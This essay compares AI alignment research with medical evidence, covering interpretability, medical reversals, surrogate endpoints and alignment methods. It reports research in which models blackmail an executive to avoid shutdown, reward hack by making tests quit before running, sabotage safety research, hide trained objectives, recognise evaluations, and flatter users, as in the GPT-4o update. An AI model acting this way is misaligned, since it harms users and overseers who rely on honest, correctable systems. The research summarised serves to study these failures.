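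The main difficulty for the Russo-Williamson thesis is that doctors have established many treatments without knowing how they worked. Aspirin was sold for some seventy years before John Vane explained its action in 1971. Defenders of the thesis reply that it requires evidence only that some mechanism exists, and that a large, careful trial can supply this. The reply saves the thesis, but it means a good enough trial may satisfy both requirements by itself. The thesis is therefore most useful where trials are small, conflicting or impossible. Its opponents may not disagree much about those cases, since the definition of evidence-based medicine quoted in *Can Evidential Pluralism mitigate bias and motivated reasoning?* plays down reasoning from the body's workings only as "sufficient grounds" for a decision.

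### Searching for a hidden objective

Interpretability researchers study a model's internal computations to explain its behaviour. *Model Medicine* compares anatomy to the search for structures in a network, and physiology to the study of how those structures act while the model runs. Interpretability researchers have an advantage over biologists because they can read every number in the network, but they have to work out what the numbers mean. Their work is mainly relevant to the comparison of the model to a patient.

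Marks and colleagues, in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), tested whether investigators could find a fault that nobody had described to them. They deliberately created the fault, first training a model on invented documents about reward models, the programs that score answers during training. According to the documents, reward models have certain biases, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams investigated the model. The three with access to its weights and training data found the fault. The fourth team could only converse with the model and did not find it.

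This is good evidence that investigators with access can find a hidden fault. It is weaker evidence for interpretability, because the successful teams could also search the training data, which described the biases. The study also did not randomly assign a large number of matched teams, so differences in skill may have played a part. A cleaner comparison would give some teams the weights without the training data.

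### From reading a model to treating it

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduced a method called the Jacobian lens and tested it on several of Anthropic's Claude models. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers for every word or part of a word. The method calculates how small changes to the numbers at each layer affect the final layer, then averages the results over a thousand texts. The averages form a matrix, which is a grid of multipliers. Multiplying a list of numbers by this matrix estimates what the list will contribute to the final layer, and the model's last step turns that estimate into a score for each word in its vocabulary. The top-scoring words are those that the numbers make the model more likely to say, either immediately or later on.

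When the researchers asked the model how many legs the animal that spins webs has, "spider" scored highly in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced the part of the model's internal numbers that stood for "spider" with the part for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, such swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Because the researchers intervened, this is stronger evidence that the "spider" step affects the answer than a finding that "spider" and "8" tend to appear together.

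The same experiments showed that models also use other pathways. After a passage in Spanish, the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French". The model then named the language as French and Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it, but when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. Gurnee and colleagues accept that well-practised misbehaviour might likewise bypass what the lens can detect. By the standard of Howick, Glasziou and Aronson, this incomplete knowledge of the mechanism makes a reassuring reading poor evidence that a model is safe. An alarming reading is more useful because it gives researchers something specific to test.

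The researchers tested one such reading in a staged scenario. Sonnet 4.5, acting as an email assistant, learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. It never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. But the lens picked up words such as "leverage". It also picked up "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that the model recognised it was in a test (evaluation awareness). When the researchers suppressed the signals for "fake" and related words, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7%). It still did not attempt blackmail in the other 167, so recognising the test explains only part of its good behaviour.

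The researchers also applied the lens to the model Marks and colleagues had built. "Reward" or "bias" appeared among the high-scoring words even when the question was ordinary arithmetic, and neither appeared in a comparison model without the hidden objective. But the researchers already knew which words to look for, like a radiologist who reads a scan after seeing the biopsy result.

Their most interesting experiment derived a treatment from the mechanism. If a model reasons partly with things it might say, then training it to answer questions about its conduct well should also change how it acts without being asked. They took unfinished records of Haiku 4.5 at work, inserted a question inviting reflection, and trained it only on reflections that applied principles from Anthropic's constitution. Its behaviour improved on tasks that contained no such question. Suppressing the concepts the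 training had implanted largely undid the improvement.

This resembles the early work on insulin, in which researchers predicted a treatment from a mechanism and then tried it. The reversal adds to the evidence that the treatment worked for the expected reason. But the developer ran the experiment on its own model. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* collects opinions from invited experts, including two neuroscientists whose theory inspired much of the work. *J-Space*, a blog post, reproduces a small example of the lens on an open model. Neither independently repeats the training experiment.

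### Model Medicine

*Model Medicine*, by the physician Jihoon Jeong, argues that interpretability needs a clinical practice built on top of it. The paper draws on the history of medicine, in which Andreas Vesalius established human anatomy as a science in 1543, Rudolf Virchow traced disease to cells in 1858, and William Osler systematized bedside diagnosis and treatment in the late nineteenth century. Jeong places interpretability between Vesalius and Virchow. Researchers can see inside a model, but they cannot yet tell one condition from another and choose a treatment accordingly.

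The history ends before controlled trials became routine, so it gives little reason to be confident in treatment. Osler was an excellent diagnostician, but in his 1892 textbook he still recommended bleeding some robust patients at the onset of pneumonia.

Jeong proposes five layers of diagnosis, and is frank about how few of them exist:

| Layer | What it examines | State in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
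| Core | The network's weights and internal activity | Working software |
| Phenotype | The model's behaviour | Tests designed but not validated at scale |
| Shell | Its instructions, memory and tools | Concept only |
| Pathway | How the network and its surroundings affect each other | Concept only |
| Temporal | Changes in all of these over time | Concept only |

The working software, Neural MRI, combines existing interpretability techniques. Jeong demonstrates it in four cases, using small models and, for the most part, the unfinished sentence "The capital of France is". The first case scans Google's Gemma to establish a healthy baseline. The second compares it with Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, and finds that they process text so differently that any of them could look abnormal beside another. In the third, Jeong disrupts Gemma's components one at a time, in 30 ways, and its top answer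 never changes. The fourth case tests each model before and after instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow requests:

| Model | Top answer before tuning | Top answer after | Disruptions that changed it before | Disruptions that changed it after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | "a" | "Paris" | 0 of 30 | 8 of 24 |
| Llama | "Paris" | "Paris" | 4 of 24 | 2 of 24 |
| Qwen | "Paris" | "Paris" | 3 of 24 | 3 of 24 |

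Jeong concludes that tuning produces a fragile answer when the original model lacks the necessary circuit, that it strengthens a weak circuit, and that it barely changes a strong one. He says a scan of the original model can therefore predict the effect of tuning. But he drew this rule from the same three models it explains, so it is a hypothesis to test on new models. The result for Gemma is also hard to interpret, because its stable answer before tuning was the word "a", which is little evidence of how robustly it could name the capital of France.

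None of the four cases involves treating any of the five syndromes that Jeong defines, such as "Shell-Core Conflict Syndrome", a clash between a model's instructions and its dispositions. He calls the therapeutic part of his framework "entirely theoretical". In his one formal case report, he studied a small model from the company Mistral in a simulated economy. The model survived 95% of the time when its instructions gave it the role of a citizen and 15% of the time when they gave it the role of a merchant. Jeong first classified this as a disorder, then withdrew the diagnosis. He points out that a cardiologist who sees an irregular heartbeat during a treadmill test does not diagnose heart disease on that evidence alone.

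### Does a diagnosis predict the response to treatment?

*Medicine for artificial intelligence* (Kato, Komura and colleagues, 2025) goes further in naming faults. It lists 45 disorders in nine chapters, in the style of the *DSM*, the American manual of psychiatric diagnosis. Each entry has diagnostic criteria and "presumed interventions". The list divides hallucination, in which a model presents false information as fact, into several disorders, including misreading the prompt and failing to retrieve the right information. Kato, Komura and colleagues prepared the list with the help of language models and edited it by hand, without seeking expert consensus.

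Kato and colleagues propose using a statistic called Cohen's kappa to measure how often different people reach the same diagnosis. Kappa is the amount by which agreement exceeds chance, divided by the most it could exceed chance. If two people agree on 80% of faults and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.3 divided by 0.5, or 0.6. Researchers on both projects admire the 1980 edition of the *DSM*, which gave psychiatrists explicit criteria so that they would diagnose more consistently.

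Doctors can agree on a diagnosis that doesn't help them choose a treatment. They may all agree that two patients are anaemic, but iron will cure only the one who lacks iron. A diagnosis of iron deficiency is useful because it predicts who will respond to iron.

Researchers could test a diagnosis of hallucination in the same way. Kato and colleagues want to separate hallucinations caused by scarce data from those caused by decoding, the procedure that picks each next word from the model's probabilities. If the distinction is useful, results might look like these invented figures for false statements per 100 answers:

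| Diagnosis | No treatment | More training data | Different decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 20 | 8 | 19 |
| Faulty decoding | 20 | 19 | 8 |

If each treatment instead reduced the errors to 13 in both groups, a developer could skip the diagnosis. The researchers would also have to diagnose the fault before trying the treatments. If they diagnosed faulty decoding because changing the decoding had fixed the fault, the diagnosis would always match the treatment that worked.

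Neither project reports a test of this kind. Jeong's comparison of three tuned models comes closest, but the result seemed to depend on how strongly each model already favoured "Paris", which a developer can measure without diagnosing a disorder.

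## How often did confident treatments prove useless or harmful?

Many treatments enter routine use before anyone has tested them properly. Researchers call it a medical reversal when a better study shows that an established practice is no better than what it replaced, or is worse. A new drug that fails its first trial does not count, because doctors have not yet adopted it.

### Counting reversals

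In *A decade of reversal* (2013), the physician Vinay Prasad and colleagues reviewed every original article that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published from 2001 to 2010. Of these, 1,344 tested a medical practice, but only 27% of those tested one already in use, according to Advisory Board's *Mayo Clinic 146 common practices we should reconsider* (2013). HospiMedica's *Reversal of established medical practice common* reports that 146 of those 363 articles (40%) reversed the established practice, 138 (38%) reaffirmed it, and the rest were inconclusive.

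Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019) did a larger count in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, accepting only randomized trials as evidence. They covered *JAMA* and the *Lancet* from 2003 to 2017, and the *New England Journal* from 2011 to 2017. They found 415 apparent reversals among 3,017 trials, then dropped 19 that a systematic review contradicted, leaving 396. A third count, *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis*, covers cancer journals.

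| Count | Reversals | Share of all the studies | Share of studies that tested an established practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A decade of reversal* | 146 | 11% of 1,344 | 40% of 363 |
| Herrera-Perez and colleagues | 396 | 13% of 3,017 | 24% of 1,644 |
| *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* | 64 | 4% of 1,542 | 13% of 495 |

Advisory Board opened its news report by saying that about 40% of current medical practices may be ineffective. None of these counts supports that claim, because nobody picked the practices at random. Suppose doctors use 1,000 treatments, of which 100 are useless. Researchers prefer to test treatments they doubt, so they might test 50 of the useless ones and only 75 of the 900 useful ones. They would report 50 reversals in 125 tests, or 40%, even though only 10% of all the treatments are useless. The reported share could also be too low if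 doctors never test the practices they feel surest of. Journal editors select again when they decide which trials to publish.

Some of the reversals are also less certain than others. Herrera-Perez and colleagues list the sleeping pill zopiclone as a reversal because of a trial in which 16 people took the drug and 12 took a placebo, and a trial that small can easily miss a real benefit. Systematic reviews confirmed 209 of the 396 reversals, but for the rest they were inconclusive or did not exist.

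Companies have little reason to test products that already sell, and they were the sole funders of only 9% of these studies. By comparison, they funded between 35% and 49% of the trials in a large American register from 2006 to 2014.

### Drugs for an irregular heartbeat

After a heart attack, many patients have extra beats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991), in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*, note that these beats are a risk factor for death and that doctors often treated them with drugs. The theory was that suppressing the extra beats would also prevent the rhythm disturbances that kill many of these patients. Researchers had tried to test this in the 1970s and 1980s, but according to Wiki Journal Club their studies were too small to be conclusive.

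The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial began enrolling patients at 27 clinical centres in June 1987. According to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, doctors first gave patients a drug openly and randomized only those who responded to it. By the usual measure, the treatment had therefore already worked for every patient in the comparison. The organisers stopped two of the three drugs, encainide and flecainide, in April 1989.

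NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) reports that, over an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the two drugs died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%). That is roughly one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The third drug, moricizine, stayed in the trial until August 1991, when the organisers also stopped it because of excess deaths.

Pratt and Moye point out in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* that the result surprised specialists, partly because the patients had only a moderate risk of dying from a rhythm disturbance. No individual doctor could have discovered the harm, because a doctor with 20 such patients would expect 1.7 deaths in ten months with the drugs and 0.7 without them, and any death would look like the heart disease the patient already had. There were no milder warning signs either. According to the published summary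 of the *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), fainting, heart failure and other nonfatal events were equally common in both groups, and the investigators could not say how the drugs had killed people.

### Hormones after menopause

Doctors began prescribing hormones after menopause in the 1940s, partly to delay the illnesses of old age. In the 1970s researchers linked oestrogen taken alone to cancer of the womb lining, so doctors added a second hormone to counter the risk. Herrera-Perez and colleagues recount that hormone therapy was among the most commonly prescribed medications by the 1990s. In observational studies, women who took hormones had fewer heart attacks, but they tended to be healthier and wealthier already.

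The Women's Health Initiative, a large American research programme, compared hormones with placebo. In 2002 its organisers stopped the trial of the combined treatment early, after about five years. For every 10,000 women treated for a year, those taking hormones had about seven more cases of coronary heart disease, eight more strokes and eight more invasive breast cancers than those on placebo. They also had about six fewer colorectal cancers and five fewer hip fractures. The investigators concluded that doctors should not use hormones to prevent chronic disease.

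In 2003 hormone products in the United States began to carry boxed warnings, the most prominent kind. But the women in the study had an average age of 63, according to Manatt's *FDA Initiates Removal of Warnings on Hormone Replacement Therapy* (2025), while most women who want relief from hot flushes are about ten years younger. In 2007 the investigators reanalysed their results by age and by time since menopause. Compared with women on placebo, women on hormones had slightly less coronary disease if they were less than ten years past menopause, though chance could explain the difference, and more if they were twenty or more years past it. The added risk of stroke did not clearly depend on age or time since menopause.

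On 10 November 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced that it would remove the boxed warnings from more than 20 hormone products. OPB's *The FDA removes a long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs* (2025) reports that some doctors supported the change, including the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary. According to RAPS's *FDA to remove boxed warnings from hormone therapies*, the warnings being removed concern cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and probable dementia. The warning about cancer of the womb lining stays on oestrogen-only products that act on the whole body. The new labels emphasise starting treatment before age 60 or within ten years of menopause, according to Dermatology Times' *FDA initiates removal of boxed warnings* (2025). Pharmacy Times' *FDA Approves Drug Labeling Changes to 6 Menopausal Hormone Therapy Products* (2026) reports that the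 agency had approved new labels for the first six products by February 2026.

The FDA's decision concerns how to describe the risks to women who mostly want relief from symptoms, and does not revive the belief that hormones prevent heart disease. The agency based it on a review of existing research. Some health organisations still urge caution, according to Consultant360's *HHS, FDA initiate removal black box warning hormone therapy products menopause*. Results for an age group are weaker evidence than the overall result, because each group contains fewer women and researchers can divide a trial in many ways until some difference appears. The case against hormones as a general preventive treatment therefore looks secure, but the risk to women in their fifties is less certain.

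### Putting babies to sleep on their fronts

Benjamin Spock's *Baby and Child Care* sold about 50 million copies, and from 1956 to 1985 it advised parents to put babies to sleep face down. According to *Gender-Affirming Treatment of Gender Dysphoria in Youth*, a paper that retells the episode as a warning about weak evidence, doctors thought that a baby on its back might choke on vomit, and that babies who slept on their fronts cried less and had less flattening of the head.

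Gilbert and colleagues (2005) later combined 40 observational studies of sleeping position and sudden infant death. *How to review and assess a systematic review and meta-analysis article* reports their main finding, that the studies available by 1970 already showed about three times the risk for babies who slept on their fronts. Gilbert and colleagues estimated that a systematic review in 1970 might have prevented more than 10,000 infant deaths in the United Kingdom and at least 50,000 across Europe, the United States and Australasia.

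This estimate assumes that doctors would have acted on the evidence and that parents would have listened. The threefold figure for 1970 was also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 7.47, so a cautious reader at the time could have called it a warning rather than proof. But the warning was about babies dying, and turning them onto their backs was free. Nobody had put the existing evidence together, much as happened with steroids for premature birth.

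No randomized trial has settled the matter, and *Sleep position and sleep apnea in newborns* notes that one would raise safety concerns. The change in advice is therefore not a reversal by the strict definition that Herrera-Perez and colleagues use. But the observational evidence is unusually good. *Sudden infant death syndrome prevention* reports that later studies in Europe and the United States compared babies who had died with babies who had not, and found the odds of death 2.3 to 13.1 times higher for babies who slept on their fronts. *Nonsupine Sleep Position Among US Infants* (Ding, Peng and colleagues, 2024) reports that sleep-related infant deaths in the United States fell sharply in the late 1990s, after the advice changed.

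### Why doctors did not notice

All three treatments had visible benefits. Extra heartbeats vanished from the recordings, hot flushes eased and babies cried less. The harms were much harder to see because they were uncommon and resembled things that happen anyway. Heart patients sometimes die suddenly, older women have strokes, and some infants died in their sleep before Spock gave his advice. Only a comparison of large groups could show that these events were more common with the treatments.

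The treatments were also at least partly preventive, so doctors and parents used them on many people who would have been fine without them. More than 96% of the heart patients on placebo survived the ten months. When millions receive such a treatment, even a small added risk of death can kill thousands.

An alignment method could have the same pattern of benefit and harm. If some form of safety training made a model more polite in conversation but slightly more likely to sabotage long programming tasks, most users would notice only the politeness.

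### Has an alignment method been reversed?

An alignment method has had a reversal if developers were already using it and a better test then showed it was no better than what it replaced, or worse. The best candidate is safety training for models that have learned to cheat. OpenAI's withdrawal in 2025 of a GPT-4o update that flattered users was closer to a product recall than a reversal.

In reinforcement learning, a model can sometimes get a high score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model asked to write a program may write one that quits before the tests can run, so no test fails. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic taught models about such tricks through prompt instructions or invented documents, then trained them on real Anthropic coding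 tasks where the tricks worked. The models that learned to cheat also began to do things nobody had rewarded, including sabotaging safety research and cooperating with malicious actors. This spread from a narrow fault to broad misbehaviour is called emergent misalignment.

The researchers then applied a standard remedy, reinforcement learning from human feedback, using prompts that resembled ordinary chat. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) relays their finding that misalignment fell to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on agentic tests, in which the model carries out tasks with tools. A developer who ran only the chat-like tests would have concluded that the training had removed the misalignment.

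This meets the first two conditions for a reversal but not the third. Safety training was better than nothing, since it removed some of the misalignment even on agentic tests. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, by Yudelson and Ivanov, says the training also worked in the same study when the researchers used more varied prompts. The original training apparently fell short because it was too narrow, much as a drug may clear an infection from the blood but not from the bone.

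Dubiński and colleagues found a milder version of the same problem. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, which made it broadly misaligned, and then on 10,000 examples of good answers. Afterwards, it gave almost no bad answers to ordinary questions. When they asked it to format its answers as Python code, the rate of bad answers was about ten times higher, though still only 0.41%. The effect was much larger when they mixed good and bad examples in a single round of training. With 20% insecure code in the mix, fewer than 0.4% of answers to ordinary prompts were misaligned, compared with 22.3% when the prompt asked for Python formatting. Earlier research on sleeper agents, models with a deliberately planted trigger, also found that safety training could leave the triggered behaviour in place.

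### Inoculation prompting

MacDiarmid and colleagues had more success with a method called inoculation prompting. During training, the developer adds an instruction that requests or permits the unwanted behaviour, then removes the instruction before using the model. In an example from Tan and colleagues' *Inoculation Prompting*, a model trained on Spanish replies in capital letters would normally learn both habits. If each training example begins with "You always speak in Spanish", the model learns to use capitals but still answers in English once the instruction is removed.

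The proposed explanation for why reward hacking leads to broader misalignment is that a model's pretraining text links cheating with bad character, so training it to cheat also strengthens the rest of that character. If the instructions allow cheating, a model can cheat and still be an obedient assistant. Dubiński and colleagues report that giving such instructions during training, called inoculation prompting, reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in Anthropic's experiments, and that the company has begun to use it in training Claude.

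Three other groups have tried to reproduce the original fault. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), working at the UK's AI Security Institute, used four open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Yudelson and Ivanov let two models discover the tricks for themselves on a wider range of coding tasks. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained a Llama model on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests.

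| Study | Models | Broad misalignment after learning to cheat | Effect of inoculation prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Anthropic's own | Yes | Reduced it by 75% to 90% |
| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS, two sizes of each | In some models and on some tests | No clear benefit |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b | Almost none | Not tested |
| Jose and Stastny | Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | Reduced it to about the level of models that never cheated |

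Researchers will struggle to test a cure for a disease they cannot reliably reproduce. One of Golechha and colleagues' models misbehaved 65% of the time on a test that gave it the chance to frame a colleague, but only 2.5% to 5.5% of the time on the other tests. Golechha and colleagues agreed with a commenter that low rates and wide error bars made their inoculation results hard to interpret. Yudelson and Ivanov even tried the opposite of inoculation, telling a model that cheating was terrible while rewarding it for cheating, and still produced no broad misalignment.

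Researchers can also overestimate how well the treatment works. Removing the instruction changes the prompt, and an unfamiliar prompt may by itself make a learned behaviour less likely to appear. Riché and Warncke examined seven experimental set-ups in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* and concluded that researchers can misread their results for this reason. As in medicine, a placebo can control for this. According to *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, inoculation reduced misalignment in three small models from about 7% to 0.2–0.3% and did better than placebo prompts, so part of the effect seems to be real.

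The behaviour can return if something in a later prompt resembles the inoculation. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, it said its name was Hitler 31% of the time when asked in the format of the training questions. With inoculation, most versions of the model rarely or never did so. But when they put the inoculation instruction back, the rate rose to nearly 100%, and for some versions even an instruction to avoid unexpected characters could make the model call itself Hitler. These experiments differ from Anthropic's, in which the model learned from its own attempts and reasoned before answering. When Dubiński and colleagues added either feature to other experiments, the problem shrank but did not disappear.

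Jose and Stastny also tested a new variant, intended to make the protection last through later training that a developer might not control. They first trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. The model then described reward hacking favourably, even under hostile questioning. But after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs without the documents. As with the heart drugs, the measure meant to show that the treatment worked improved while the outcome got worse. The variant was new, so its failure was not a reversal of an established treatment. Jose and Stastny also caution that developers' own training on such documents is probably much larger and may work better.

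Neither safety training nor inoculation prompting has had a clear reversal, but researchers have tested few alignment methods well enough for a reversal to be possible. The studies of inoculation prompting use different models, instructions and kinds of training, often with only a handful of runs per condition, so a contrary result may reflect any of these differences. They also treat the model as the patient, and none measures whether the public is better off. The absence of reversals is therefore weak evidence that current methods work. Similarly, no large trial had contradicted doctors' use of antiarrhythmic drugs by 1986, the year before the heart trial began.

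## Can a quick measurement stand in for the outcome that matters?

More than 200,000 Americans a year were taking drugs for an irregular heartbeat before a trial showed that the drugs killed patients. Doctors had relied on a surrogate outcome, a quick measurement used in place of the outcome that matters. They counted extra heartbeats instead of measuring whether patients lived.

Researchers use surrogates because the real outcome may take years to appear and thousands of patients to measure. Fleming and DeMets, in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (1996), describe a trial of finasteride, a drug that might prevent prostate cancer. A trial that counted deaths or cancers with symptoms could have needed more than 50,000 men. The organisers looked for cancer in biopsies instead, and needed about a third as many. But roughly 30% of men over 50 have prostate cancer without symptoms, and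 fewer than 3% develop a fatal one. The drug could therefore lead to fewer positive biopsies without saving anyone's life.

### Prentice's criteria

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out what a surrogate must do to replace the true outcome. *Informed decision‐making* quotes his definition, which in plain terms requires that a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate also be a valid test of whether it affects the outcome. DeMets, in *Role and Potential of Surrogate Outcomes*, gives the two main conditions in symbols. T is the true outcome, S the surrogate and Z the treatment, and the vertical bar means "given":

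P(T | S) ≠ P(T)

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

The upper line means that knowing the surrogate changes the probability of the outcome. The lower line is much more demanding. Once researchers know a patient's surrogate, also knowing which treatment the patient received must not change that probability further, which means the treatment's whole effect has to show up in the surrogate. Prentice also required that any effect on the surrogate change the average risk of the outcome.

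Suppose that half of untreated patients have a high level of some marker in their blood. Of these, 15% die, compared with 5% of patients with a low level. A drug reduces the share of patients with a high level to 30%. If it did nothing else, deaths would fall by 2 percentage points, from 10% to 8%. But the drug also damages the liver, which adds 5 points to everyone's risk:

| | Without the drug | With the drug |
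|---|---|---|
| Patients with a high marker | 50% | 30% |
| Deaths among patients with a high marker | 15% | 20% |
| Deaths among patients with a low marker | 5% | 10% |
| Deaths among all patients | 10% | 13% |

The drug improves the marker but raises the death rate by 3 percentage points, a result statisticians call the surrogate paradox. A doctor could easily miss it, because patients with a low marker do better than the rest whether or not they take the drug. The marker fails Prentice's stricter condition, since a patient with a low level has a 5% risk of death without the drug and a 10% risk with it.

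To check whether a marker can stand in for deaths, researchers must count deaths in both groups, which is the work the marker was supposed to save. The check is still imperfect because some patients in the drug group have a low marker only because of the drug, so they may differ in other ways from untreated patients with the same level. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* notes that Prentice's method for this check does not support causal claims. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls the method's main requirement a very high and probably unrealistic standard.

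### How surrogates fail

Fleming and DeMets describe four ways a surrogate can mislead. The surrogate may be a sign of the disease but play no part in causing the outcome. The disease may harm patients by several routes, and the drug may block only the one the surrogate measures. The drug may work by a route the surrogate doesn't measure. Finally, the drug may have effects unrelated to the disease, like the liver damage in the example.

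Cholesterol illustrates the last problem, because as a surrogate it misled doctors about one group of treatments but not about another. Across 50 randomized trials of older drugs, diets and other treatments that lowered cholesterol, deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24% and overall deaths rose by 1%. Then a Scandinavian trial of simvastatin, a statin, found that the drug cut cholesterol by 25% and total deaths by 30%.

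A surrogate can also hide a benefit. DeMets recounts a trial of 1,441 people with diabetes that tested whether strict control of blood sugar protects eyesight. Early counts of tiny swellings in the blood vessels of the eye suggested that strict control was making their eyes worse, but longer follow-up showed that it clearly reduced visual impairment.

Researchers can test how far to trust a surrogate by comparing many completed trials. For each trial, they calculate how much the treatment changed the surrogate and how much it changed the true outcome, then check whether the two effects are correlated. In *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?*, DeMets, Psaty and Fleming discuss such a comparison for checkpoint inhibitors, cancer drugs that help the immune system attack tumours. Patients whose tumours shrink live longer than those whose tumours do not. But across 24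 trials, the correlation between a drug's effect on shrinkage and its effect on survival was only 0.57, where 1 would be perfect, and it could plausibly have been as low as 0.23. According to *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, proposed surrogates usually predict which patients will do better, but less often predict which treatments will work better.

Blood pressure is the standard example of a successful surrogate, a measurement that stands in for the outcome that matters. Trials had shown that lowering it prevents heart attacks and strokes, so when Ellenberg wrote *Surrogate endpoints* (1993), a new drug for high blood pressure needed only to lower it. However, DeMets and colleagues warn that researchers validate a surrogate for particular drugs or classes of drug, and that it may fail for others.

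### Cancer drugs

The FDA has approved many cancer drugs on surrogates. One is the response rate, the share of patients whose tumours shrink by at least 30%. Another is progression-free survival, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies. Since 1992 the agency has also offered accelerated approval, which allows a drug for a serious condition onto the market if a surrogate is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The company must then run further trials to confirm the benefit.

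In 2015 Chul Kim and Vinay Prasad followed up on the cancer drugs approved from 2008 to 2012. The ASCO Post's *Few Oncology Drugs Approved on Surrogate Endpoints Currently Have Evidence of Survival* reports that 36 of the 54 approvals relied on a surrogate. After a median of 4.4 years, 5 of the 36 drugs had been shown to lengthen life, 18 had failed to show this, and the effect of the other 13 was unknown.

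*An empirical analysis of overall survival in drug approvals* (Elbaz, Haslam and Prasad, 2024) extended the count to 392 approvals between 2006 and January 2023. Of the approvals based on surrogates, researchers had later tested 147 for an effect on survival and found a benefit in 38 (26%). Elsewhere the paper gives 29 of 153 (19%), but on either count most of the drugs tested did not show a benefit.

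The other drugs may still be useful. A trial may be too small to detect longer survival, and patients in the comparison group often receive the drug once their cancer grows, which narrows the difference between the groups. A drug can also help patients without extending their lives, for example by relieving pain, but a smaller tumour on a scan is not a benefit they can feel.

Waiting for survival results would also have shortened lives. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) studied 90 accelerated approvals and the roughly 179,000 older Americans who received the drugs early. About 45% got a drug that lengthens survival, and early access gained an estimated 76,000 years of life. Three of the 90 approvals accounted for 68% of that gain. Approval based on surrogates let through a few very good drugs along with many that did little, and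 doctors could not use the surrogates to distinguish them.

Confirmatory trials are supposed to show whether drugs approved on a quick measurement help patients, but they can be slow. AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) reports on 46 approvals that had had at least five years for these trials. Companies had withdrawn 22% from the market, and for 15% the trials were still running after a median of 6.3 years. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that the most beneficial drugs tend to finish their trials soonest, so a long delay suggests that a drug may be less beneficial.

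### What developers measure

The outcomes that matter most in alignment are hard to observe before release. If a model seriously harmed someone in one conversation in a million, a developer who checked 10,000 conversations would have a 99% chance of finding nothing. Other failures may come late. A model might handle small tasks honestly and betray its users only once they had given it control of something valuable.

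Developers therefore rely on quick measurements, such as refusal rates (the share of harmful requests a model turns down), benchmarks (fixed sets of test problems) and user ratings of answers. These are all surrogates, and a refusal rate can fail much as the blood marker did. Training a model to refuse more questions about poisons may stop a few poisoners, but the model may also turn away a parent whose child has swallowed bleach. The refusal rate would improve either way. A model can also score well because it recognises that it is being tested.

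### The flattering update

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. In an example from *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a user who pretended to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT wrote them.

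OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, along with other changes that each looked beneficial when tested separately. In its early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

OpenAI's automated tests before release generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, which compares two versions by giving them to different users, and the small number who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and no release test measured it. OpenAI gave more weight to the test results than to the testers' impressions and released the update.

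By Sunday the company could see that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

An A/B test usually assigns users at random, so it is the closest thing here to a randomized trial. But randomization deals with confounding, and OpenAI's problem was the choice of outcome. Users may well have liked the update, but when the model is compared to a drug, the outcome that matters is whether it was good for them. The company had also used thumbs-up ratings both to train the model and as part of the A/B test, so the test was unlikely to reveal a fault in the ratings.

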